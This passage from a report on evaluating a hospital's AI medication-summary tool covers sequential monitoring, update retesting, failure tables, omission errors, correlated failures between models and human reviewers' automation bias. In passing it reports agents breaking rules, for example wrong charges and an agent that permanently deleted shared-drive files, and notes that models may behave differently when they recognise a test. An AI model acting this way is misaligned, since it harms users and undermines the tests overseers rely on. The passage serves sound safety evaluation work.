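Once the tool is in use, the hospital wants to notice quickly if it gets worse. Suppose that in the tests 1% of summaries contained a serious error, and the hospital would act if the rate reached 2%. With a sample size fixed in advance, it would have to check about 1,550 summaries to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the increase.

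A sequential test usually needs fewer. The method is Abraham Wald's, from the 1940s. A pharmacist checks randomly chosen summaries one at a time and keeps a running score, which starts at zero:

serious error: add ln(0.02/0.01) ≈ 0.693

no serious error: add ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ −0.01015

The hospital concludes that the error rate has doubled if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.944, and that it is still 1% if the score reaches −2.944. One error raises the score by about as much as 68 correct summaries lower it, and about 290 correct summaries in a row are enough to reach −2.944.

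If the rate has doubled to 2%, each checked summary adds an average of 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015 ≈ 0.0039 to the score. The test ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, so the average final score is about (0.95 − 0.05) × 2.944 ≈ 2.65. The test therefore takes an average of about 2.65 / 0.0039 ≈ 680 checked summaries. If the rate is still 1%, it takes about 850 on average.

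If the pharmacist checks one summary in ten, 680 checks take about four months. The tool produces about 6,800 summaries in that time, including about 68 more with serious errors than it would have at the old rate. Rarer failures take much longer to detect. Telling whether the tool omits an anticoagulant from one summary in 500 or one in 250 would take about 3,400 checks, or 20 months at the same pace.

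The hospital also has to keep testing after the tool passes. If it restarts the test after each pass, it can expect a false alarm about once every 17,000 checks. But if the rate doubles midway through a test, the good results from before the change will delay the alarm. A variation called CUSUM avoids this by resetting the score to zero whenever it falls below zero, but it raises false alarms more often with the same upper limit.

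### When the right answers come late

The calculation assumes that the pharmacist learns the right answer immediately. This is nearly true if she checks a summary against the full record. But if the record itself is wrong, she may not discover the error until the patient bleeds weeks later, if at all. A hospital that waits for reports of harm will learn only about the errors that someone noticed. If doctors have come to trust the tool and stopped checking its output, reports may even fall as it gets worse.

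The system can also influence the recorded outcomes used to judge it. In the four-system sepsis study, a patient counted as septic only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, and the case would then count as a correct prediction. The researchers found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which is some reassurance but can't rule out the effect.

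While labels are missing, the hospital can monitor substitutes. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, suggests monitoring the distribution of predicted risks, confidence levels and input statistics, and periodically checking newly labelled cases. The hospital could chart the average number of drugs per summary and the share of patients listed as taking an anticoagulant for each ward. If that share fell from 10% to 6% in the week after a software update, the hospital could investigate without waiting for a patient to have a bleed.

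A substitute for measuring accuracy, such as the alert rate, can reveal a change without showing whether the system has become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied the first version of Epic's sepsis model at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused the alerts anyway after nurses complained that there were too many. This was reasonable because staff have to respond to alerts whether or not they are accurate.

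### New versions of the model

A supplier's update can change every output at once, so the hospital has to decide which of its evidence still applies. In *AssuranceOps*, DNV, which sells assurance services, recommends linking each claim about a system to its evidence so that engineers can see what they can reuse after an update and what they must verify again.

Much of the hospital's work doesn't depend on the model version. The hazard analysis, the tolerable failure rates and the answer key remain valid if the use is the same. The tests of the program that compares summaries with the pharmacy's list also remain valid, as long as the new model writes drug names in a form the program can read. The measured failure rate, the confidence thresholds and the conformal cut-offs apply only to the old version. Evidence about human review carries over only in part. Pharmacists may have caught nine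 in ten of the old version's omissions because it tended to omit familiar drugs, and the new version may omit different ones.

Retesting can take much less work than the first test. The hospital can run the new version on the 1,500 sealed records and use software to compare its lists with the answer key. If the new version omits no anticoagulants, it has passed the test itself, and pharmacists need to check only the entries that differ. This works only if neither the supplier nor the staff who adjust the prompt have used those records. If the hospital tries ten versions and keeps the best, it needs fresh records for the final test. It also needs to retest after changing the prompt or the software that selects documents, since either can alter the summaries as much as a new model can.

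Regulators also have to decide which updates need fresh approval. Requiring it for every improvement may lead a company to stop improving its product, but allowing any change without it may make the product unsafe. For medical devices, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022 and the agency explained in final guidance in December 2024. When a company applies to sell an AI device, it can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need another review.

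Such a plan suits a company that retrains its own image classifier on more scans and can say beforehand what accuracy the new version must reach. It is harder to write for a product built on someone else's language model, because the company can't describe changes that the supplier hasn't announced. The company can still commit to the tests that any new version must pass. The hospital could likewise require in its contract that the supplier keep the current version available until the next one has passed a test on the sealed records and a silent run.

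## Finding out how the system fails

A new version of the hospital's tool could pass the sealed test with the same failure rate as the old one and still be more dangerous. Suppose each version makes a mistake in one summary in 100. Most of the old version's mistakes are drugs listed twice, which doctors notice and ignore, while most of the new version's are missing allergies, which doctors have no reason to notice. The hospital might reasonably let doctors rely on only the old version, but it would have to look at the mistakes to know that.

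The severity of failures varies just as much in other kinds of work. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

A hospital that knows what triggers a failure may be able to avoid it. If every omission comes from a record of more than 300 pages, software can send those records to the doctor, and she can rely on the tool for the rest. If omissions are equally common in every kind of record, the hospital can't use such a rule.

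It also matters whether a failure repeats. If the tool drops a drug from a certain record on every run, staff can reproduce the failure, look for the cause and check that a fix works. If it drops the drug on only one run in five, the failure is harder to reproduce, but a second run will usually include the drug, and staff can then see that the two outputs differ.

Testers can investigate triggers and repeatability together. They rerun the system on each record it failed on, perhaps ten times, and then change one thing about the record at a time. They might shorten it or move the letter that mentions the drug to the front. If the omission disappears only when they move the letter, the letter's position is probably the trigger, and they can look for other records with a similar layout.

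### A failure table

Engineers often organise this work with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists each way a system can fail, what might cause it, what harm could follow and what would catch it. Part of the hospital's table might look like this:

| Failure | Possible trigger | Possible harm | Would the doctor notice? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy omitted | Only an old letter mentions it | Severe reaction to a new drug | Unlikely, because nothing looks wrong | Ask the patient; compare with the record's allergy field |
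| Dose invented | The record names the drug but gives no dose | Overdose or ineffective treatment | Only if the dose is unusual | Reject any dose that does not appear in the record |
| Wrong patient | Two patients share a name | Treatment based on someone else's drugs | Sometimes, if the age or diagnosis doesn't fit | Compare patient numbers before the model runs |
| Stale data | The patient stopped a drug after the last update | Doctor restarts a drug that made the patient ill | Unlikely, because the entry looks normal | Show the date of each entry; ask the patient |

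The failures in the last two rows can happen even when the model correctly summarises the documents it received. The safeguards have gaps too, since the allergy field won't help if nobody copied the allergy into it from the old letter, and an unconscious patient can't answer questions.

Many organisations score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. This can be misleading, because a rare but lethal failure with scores of 10, 1 and 3 gets the same product, 30, as a common nuisance with scores of 2, 5 and 3. The hospital should deal with the severe failures first, and add a row whenever a test reveals a failure that nobody had anticipated.

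### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues ran one of the broadest studies of how AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, fail. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. Tau-bench simulates an airline service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks without known faults.

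Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's sampling randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data it received. After each task they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

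| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

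The outcome metric distinguishes an agent that succeeds on the same 60% of tasks every time from one that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, although both have a 60% success rate. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and the metric is the average over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is hard to interpret without the success rate. With five runs per task, the metric also slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents, because an agent whose results are coin tosses scores 0.2 on average rather than 0.

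Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, so agents that could complete a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to approach a task. Some of the smaller models' consistency may come from repeatedly failing the same tasks.

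Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but several lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions. A hospital that edits its prompt should therefore expect the change to affect accuracy, even if the meaning stays the same.

Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. On tau-bench, the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, but 26 tasks are too few to estimate their rate. Confidence scores were of little use for choosing which tau-bench results to accept. For most models, setting aside the least confident results worked no better than setting aside results at random. It worked modestly better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

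The study covers only two benchmarks, uses one software setup for each, and relies on a language model to judge violations. Turning off the randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The overall score is also less separate from accuracy than intended, because a third of it comes from the Brier score, which reflects accuracy as well as confidence. Some of the small gain in reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy.

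### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Two equally accurate models can deserve different treatment if they fail in different ways. If a model fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, engineers can debug it or avoid giving it those tasks, but they can't do this if the failures change from run to run. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that making models more capable would solve this problem if accuracy reached 100%, because a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent. But they point out that current models are far from that on realistic agent tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

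The point about harder benchmarks applies less to the hospital, whose task doesn't get harder as models improve. A future tool might omit an anticoagulant from only one summary in 10,000, but at 20,000 summaries a year that would be about two omissions. The hospital would need to know whether anyone was likely to notice them.

### Errors of omission

Medical advice shows how much a test can miss if it checks only what a model wrote. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 questions that doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford Health Care, altering the details to protect patients. Eight language models proposed actions a doctor might take in each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions.

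Twenty-nine physicians rated the actions on a nine-point scale, with three physicians rating each action. The scale covered the harm of taking a wrong action and of omitting a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three raters considered it severe. The physicians also chose 1,000 variations of the cases that should not have changed the advice.

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest rates of potential severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and every model did worse when irrelevant details changed.

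These percentages are scores on a chosen set of cases, not rates of injury to patients. The language model that graded the answers often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting. The share of omissions that would endanger someone may therefore be lower. But the list of actions came from language models. If none of the eight proposed an important action, it could be missing from the list, and no system would lose marks for omitting it.

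Many tests miss omissions because they start from the system's output. If a patient takes ten drugs and the summary correctly lists nine, a tester who checks each line of the summary against the record will find no mistakes. To find the missing drug, the tester has to start from the record and look for each drug in the summary. Automatic checks for invented statements usually start from the output too, looking for support for each claim, so a summary that correctly listed only one drug would pass. The pharmacists should therefore finish their answer key before they see the summary.

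Omissions also need their own score, because the pattern of omissions can differ between models. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm of omissions in medical answers from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky activity less dangerous), GPT-5.2 scored 4, while five other models scored 1 or 2. But in several other scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 0.

Combining failures of different severity into one number requires weights, and researchers choose very different ones. Wu and colleagues count a severe error as 24 times as bad as a mild one, partly because similar weights gave much the same ranking of models. In Rabanser and colleagues' harm score, the worst category counts only four times as much as the mildest. The hospital can avoid choosing weights by reporting the number of failures at each level of severity.

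### Failures nobody has seen yet

However carefully testers sort the failures they find, other kinds will appear in use. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how often. If n random outputs contain N₁ types of failure that appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next output shows a new type ≈ N₁ / n

If the hospital checks 10,000 summaries and finds six types of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next summary shows a type not yet seen is about 6 in 10,000. Types found more than once don't affect this estimate, even if they appeared dozens of times.

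To see why, imagine removing one of the 10,000 summaries at random and treating it as the next one to arrive. It would contain a type absent from the other 9,999 only if it contained one of the six types that appeared only once. The chance of picking such a summary is 6 in 10,000.

Over a year of 20,000 summaries, the hospital should expect about 12 with failures of a kind it never saw in testing. This figure is rough, because the count of six could easily have been three or ten by chance. The estimate also depends on how testers define a type of failure. If they treat the omission of each drug as a separate type, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise, so they should settle the categories before counting.

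The method assumes that future summaries resemble the tested ones and that graders notice every kind of failure. It does not estimate how severe the unseen failures will be. The hospital can still use the estimate to decide whether to continue testing. If each new batch of records still reveals new types of failure, the failure table is far from complete.

### Common-cause failure

A hospital might try to catch unexpected failures by running a second model and sending the record to a doctor whenever the two disagree. Suppose each model omits a drug from 1% of summaries. If their failures are independent, both omit it in 0.01% of cases (0.01 × 0.01). But if the second model fails in 30% of the cases where the first does, both fail in 0.3% of cases (0.01 × 0.3), which is 30 times as many.

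Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. For language models, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) lists a shared model family, prompt template or collection of retrieved documents as possible causes, and notes that even models from different families may have been trained on the same sources. At the hospital, the greatest danger may be the shared documents. If the software fails to fetch a discharge letter, both models will omit the drug it mentions, however different they are.

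Adding more models doesn't remove a shared cause of error. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) analyses a group of models that all succeed or fail together with probability ρ and otherwise behave independently. If each has an error rate p, a majority vote can reduce the independent part of the error almost to nothing, but the shared part, ρp, remains. In the example above, ρ is about 0.29, so adding models would not bring the error rate below about 0.29%. To reach the paper's target of 3.4 errors per million, ρ would have to be below about 0.00034. The paper's formula for this limit appears to give 1 − ρ by mistake.

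*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It uses data from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each) and Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options). On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

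These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often the second fails when the first does. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, but only ten of the same ones, and give the same wrong answer to six of those ten. Their agreement rate is 60%, but the second model fails on only 10% of the questions the first gets wrong, as it would if their failures were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is wrong and the chance that they give the same answer when both are wrong.

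An appendix by Kim and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the first quantity. On Helm questions that at least one of a pair got wrong, an average pair from different companies gave the same answer about 24% of the time. Dividing by 60% suggests that both were wrong on about 40% of these questions. If the two had equal error rates, the second failed on about 57% of the first one's failures. This estimate divides one average by another, and some of the overlap reflects hard questions. The estimate also comes from models with error rates much higher than 1%, so the hospital can't use 57% as its own figure.

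A buyer can't judge independence from company names either. Google's text-unicorn and a model from another company, Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can also understate how often a whole group does. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from pairwise data predicted about 2%. The true gap may be narrower, because the number of joint failures is small and a wrong answer key would make every model appear to fail. Even so, groups with identical pairwise correlations can have different rates of joint failure.

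A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting provides no way to identify which one. Wu and colleagues had somewhat better results when one model reviewed another's medical advice. Using a reviewer from a different company improved the score by 2.6 percentage points over self-review, although the choice of final reviewer mattered more.

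The hospital should therefore measure joint failures on its own records, which takes a lot of data. If the first model omits an anticoagulant from one summary in 500, 10,000 records will yield about 20 omissions. If the second model misses six of those, the estimated overlap is 30%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

A check that uses different information is likely to help more than another model reading the same documents. For example, the pharmacy's list may include a drug that the model missed because it never received the discharge letter. If the list omits the drug, a pharmacist who reviews the prescriptions using the model's summary will miss it too, unless she opens the record or asks the patient.

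## Whether human review catches the errors

The hospital's limit of one omitted anticoagulant in 500 summaries depends on the pharmacist catching nine omissions in ten. If she catches only half, the same tool will cause five times as many bleeds. The hospital relies on the pharmacist as well as the model, so it has to measure the performance of both. Her signature on a prescription can't replace that measurement, even where a law or contract requires the signature, because, as Tan points out, a record that someone accepted an output doesn't establish that the output is correct.

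### How a review can add errors

A reviewer can miss an error or change a correct output into a wrong one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries (2%) are wrong, and the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct ones:

errors missed: 20 × 0.30 = 6

errors added: 980 × 0.01 ≈ 10

The review reduces the total from 20 errors to about 16. If a new version of the model gets only 0.5% of summaries wrong, the same reviewer misses 1.5 of its five errors and still adds about ten, so the total rises from five to about 11.

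If p is the model's error rate, s the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs she wrongly overturns, review reduces the number of errors only if

ps > (1 − p)f

With s at 70% and f at 1%, review helps only if p is above about 1.4%. A review that helped when the hospital bought the tool can therefore do harm after an update lowers p below that level, even though the reviewer works as before. The error rate after review, q, equals p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f. The earlier rule for skipping review treated q as fixed, but the hospital has to recalculate it whenever the model changes.

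The hospital should do this calculation separately for each kind of error, since some are far more serious than others. It can also have a colleague check the full record whenever the pharmacist objects, before anyone changes the prescription. Most mistaken objections will then take up time but do no harm. If the colleague rejects nine in ten mistaken objections and upholds all the justified ones, about 2.5 errors remain with the better model, instead of 11.

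### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. On average, the combinations beat people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g = 0.64), but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

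| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

The gain in content-creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks.

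Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. For identifying birds, the accuracies were 81% for people, 73% for the AI, and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, a reviewer's judgement of when to overrule a model becomes less useful as the model becomes better than her at the task.

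Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work, so individual figures may be wrong.

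Trials with doctors also show that a good model may help its user only slightly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors are trained to use AI.

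These studies don't justify dropping the hospital's review. They measure average performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average may still catch the rare error that would kill a patient. But the hospital can't assume that adding a pharmacist makes a good tool safer, so it needs to compare the tool alone, the pharmacist alone and the two together on the same cases.

### Why reviewers miss errors

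Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows it to be wrong. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right answer, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that the bias is stronger when an output is harder to check, which is a concern when the output is a summary of several hundred pages.

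Experience seems to protect people somewhat. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, more advanced trainees were much less prone to the bias, but the study included only 20 trainees, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Tan cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone doesn't prevent it.

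Reviewers may also stop looking carefully when errors are rare. If the tool omits an anticoagulant from one summary in 500 and a doctor reads five summaries per shift, she will see about one such omission every 100 shifts. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, hypothesise that repeated good experiences can raise people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence warrants, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. They don't measure this effect. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when software was marking possible polyps. The doctors may have searched less thoroughly, or the marks may have reduced how much they needed to look around.

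When a model makes fewer errors, its reviewers can become less vigilant, which can cancel much of the benefit. If the tool omits an anticoagulant from one summary in 500 and the pharmacist catches 90% of the omissions, she misses an omission in one summary in 5,000. Suppose a new version makes a tenth as many omissions, but she now catches only half of them because she so rarely sees one. She then misses an omission in one summary in 10,000, so a tenfold improvement in the tool only halves the number of omissions she misses.

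### Losing the skill to review

Doctors who usually work with AI may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

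Budzyń and colleagues warn that their study was observational, so something other than the software may explain the fall. The patients in the two periods differed, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The clinics also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is as consistent with a general change, such as a heavier workload, as with a loss of skill.

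A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the improvement was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

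The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss might be temporary. The Norwegian study also can't rule out a smaller loss, because its uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites as reassuring a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software did not decline. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

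The hospital would need its doctors to compile medication lists by hand whenever the tool was out of service. It could measure how well they do this before introducing the tool, then have them do it on a few randomly chosen days each month.

### When the user is a member of the public

With many health chatbots, only the patient reviews the advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial in which 1,298 people in the UK each read up to two of ten medical scenarios. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

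| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People without a model were significantly better than people with one at naming a relevant condition, and about as good at choosing what to do.

Users did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge, for two reasons. First, their conversations with the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out symptoms. The user's opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Second, users did little to separate the right suggestions from the wrong ones. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those the users finally listed.

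Tests without real users would not have predicted this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on examination questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Language models simulating patients also did better than real users, and their results correlated only weakly with the real users' results. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) explains that ready-made cases can mislead because someone has already decided which symptoms matter, which is what a doctor does when taking a patient's history. Newer models may ask better questions than the three in the trial, but a supplier would have to show that with real users.

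### What helps, and how strong the evidence is

Explanations are the most studied remedy, but they don't reliably help. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. Tan cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often failed to improve their diagnoses, or made them worse, after seeing a model's biased answer. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

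The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, although it can't show that the explanations caused them. Explanations can make people more accurate on average even if they also make people catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 98% and 70%. If people always replace a rejected answer with the opposite one, explanations raise their accuracy from 88% to about 95% but lower the share of the model's errors they catch from 50% to 30%.

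Showing sources helps more directly, because a pharmacist can check a dose quickly if the summary links to the original prescription. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend displaying the exact passages, but they also warn that a citation can make a claim seem more credible even when the passage doesn't support it. A link also can't reveal a drug that the summary leaves out. To catch omissions, the screen would have to list the drug names that appear in the record but not in the summary.

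A reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the model's. This prevents the model from influencing her first answer, and lets the hospital see how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one. It doesn't stop her from making that change, and it uses up most of the time the model saves, so the hospital might reserve it for patients on dangerous drugs. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend similar steps that force people to think before high-impact actions, and recommend that reviewers write a justification in their own words, but they don't test either in their paper.

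Limiting reviewers' workload is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it in this setting. A pharmacist with two minutes per patient can't search a 300-page record, however alert she is. The hospital can reduce her workload by using software to compare drug lists and sending her only the disagreements and low-confidence summaries, provided it has measured what those filters miss.

Dividing the work between a person and the AI may work better than asking the person to check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though again this is only an association. In the hospital, the pharmacist could ask patients about allergies and drugs they have stopped taking, while the tool extracts the rest from the record.

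### A test with inserted errors

Inserting known errors is the most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate. It might also keep reviewers alert, but the hospital shouldn't count on that. To avoid putting current patients at risk, the hospital can add old cases to the pharmacist's normal queue, with the patients' names changed, and include faulty summaries and the prescriptions that would follow from them. The pharmacist can open the old record as usual, and if she asks to speak to the patient about a drug missing from the summary, the error counts as caught.

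1. Choose errors from the failure table, preferably real mistakes by earlier versions of the tool.
2. Insert them at close to the real rate. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 12 of 40 AI suggestions shown to 27 radiologists were wrong. Such a high rate shows how people respond to bad advice, but not whether they would notice one error in 500 cases.
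3. If the real rate would yield too few errors, test at two higher rates, such as one in 20 and one in 100. If the pharmacists catch fewer at the lower rate, expect them to catch fewer still in normal use.
4. Include ordinary staff, night shifts and normal time limits. Tell staff that tests take place but not when, since people, like models, may behave differently when they recognise a test.
5. Count the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn.
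6. Report the catch rate for each type of failure, and repeat the test after an update.

At 20,000 summaries a year, inserting one error per 100 cases gives about 200 a year. The results might be:

| Inserted error | Inserted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible dose | 50 | 48 |
| Drug the patient has never taken | 50 | 40 |
| Stopped drug listed as current | 50 | 27 |
| Missing anticoagulant | 50 | 25 |
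| Total | 200 | 140 |

The pharmacists caught 70% of errors overall but only half of the missing anticoagulants, and with 50 cases the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. The hospital had assumed they would catch 90% of these omissions when it set the tool's limit at one in 500. At 50%, the limit falls to one in 2,500, and the hospital would need 7,500 trials without an omission to support that limit, instead of 1,500. If the hospital had used the overall rate of 70%, it would have set the limit at one in 1,500 and accepted a tool that causes too many bleeds.

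## Applying safety-engineering standards to generative models

The hospital can now measure how often its tool omits a drug and how often its pharmacists notice. Companies that build nuclear shutdown systems and flight computers measure failures too, but the failure rates they have to claim are too low to confirm with any feasible amount of testing. Their regulators therefore also want evidence of how the companies designed and built the system. Safety standards set out what that evidence must contain. Most of these standards are written for systems whose exact behaviour engineers specify before building them, and nobody specifies a language model's behaviour that way.

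### What conventional standards demand

IEC 61508, the standard that defines SILs, is the basis for many others. *AI at work* (2021) lists standards for machinery and process plants among those derived from it, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures, such as a relay wearing out, from records of similar parts. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or maintenance, and recur whenever the same conditions do. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic, and most of the standard's requirements for programmers are meant to prevent mistakes or find them early.

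DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software, makes similar demands in great detail. The developer writes requirements, refines them into a design and then into code, and records the links between them. An auditor can pick any requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or pick any line of code and find the requirement it implements. This exposes code with no matching requirement, which might do something nobody intended.

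The developer also measures structural coverage, how much of the code the tests exercise. For moderately critical software, the tests must run every statement. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program blocks a dose if the dose exceeds the maximum, or if the patient has kidney disease and the kidneys clear the drug. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can show this for all three.

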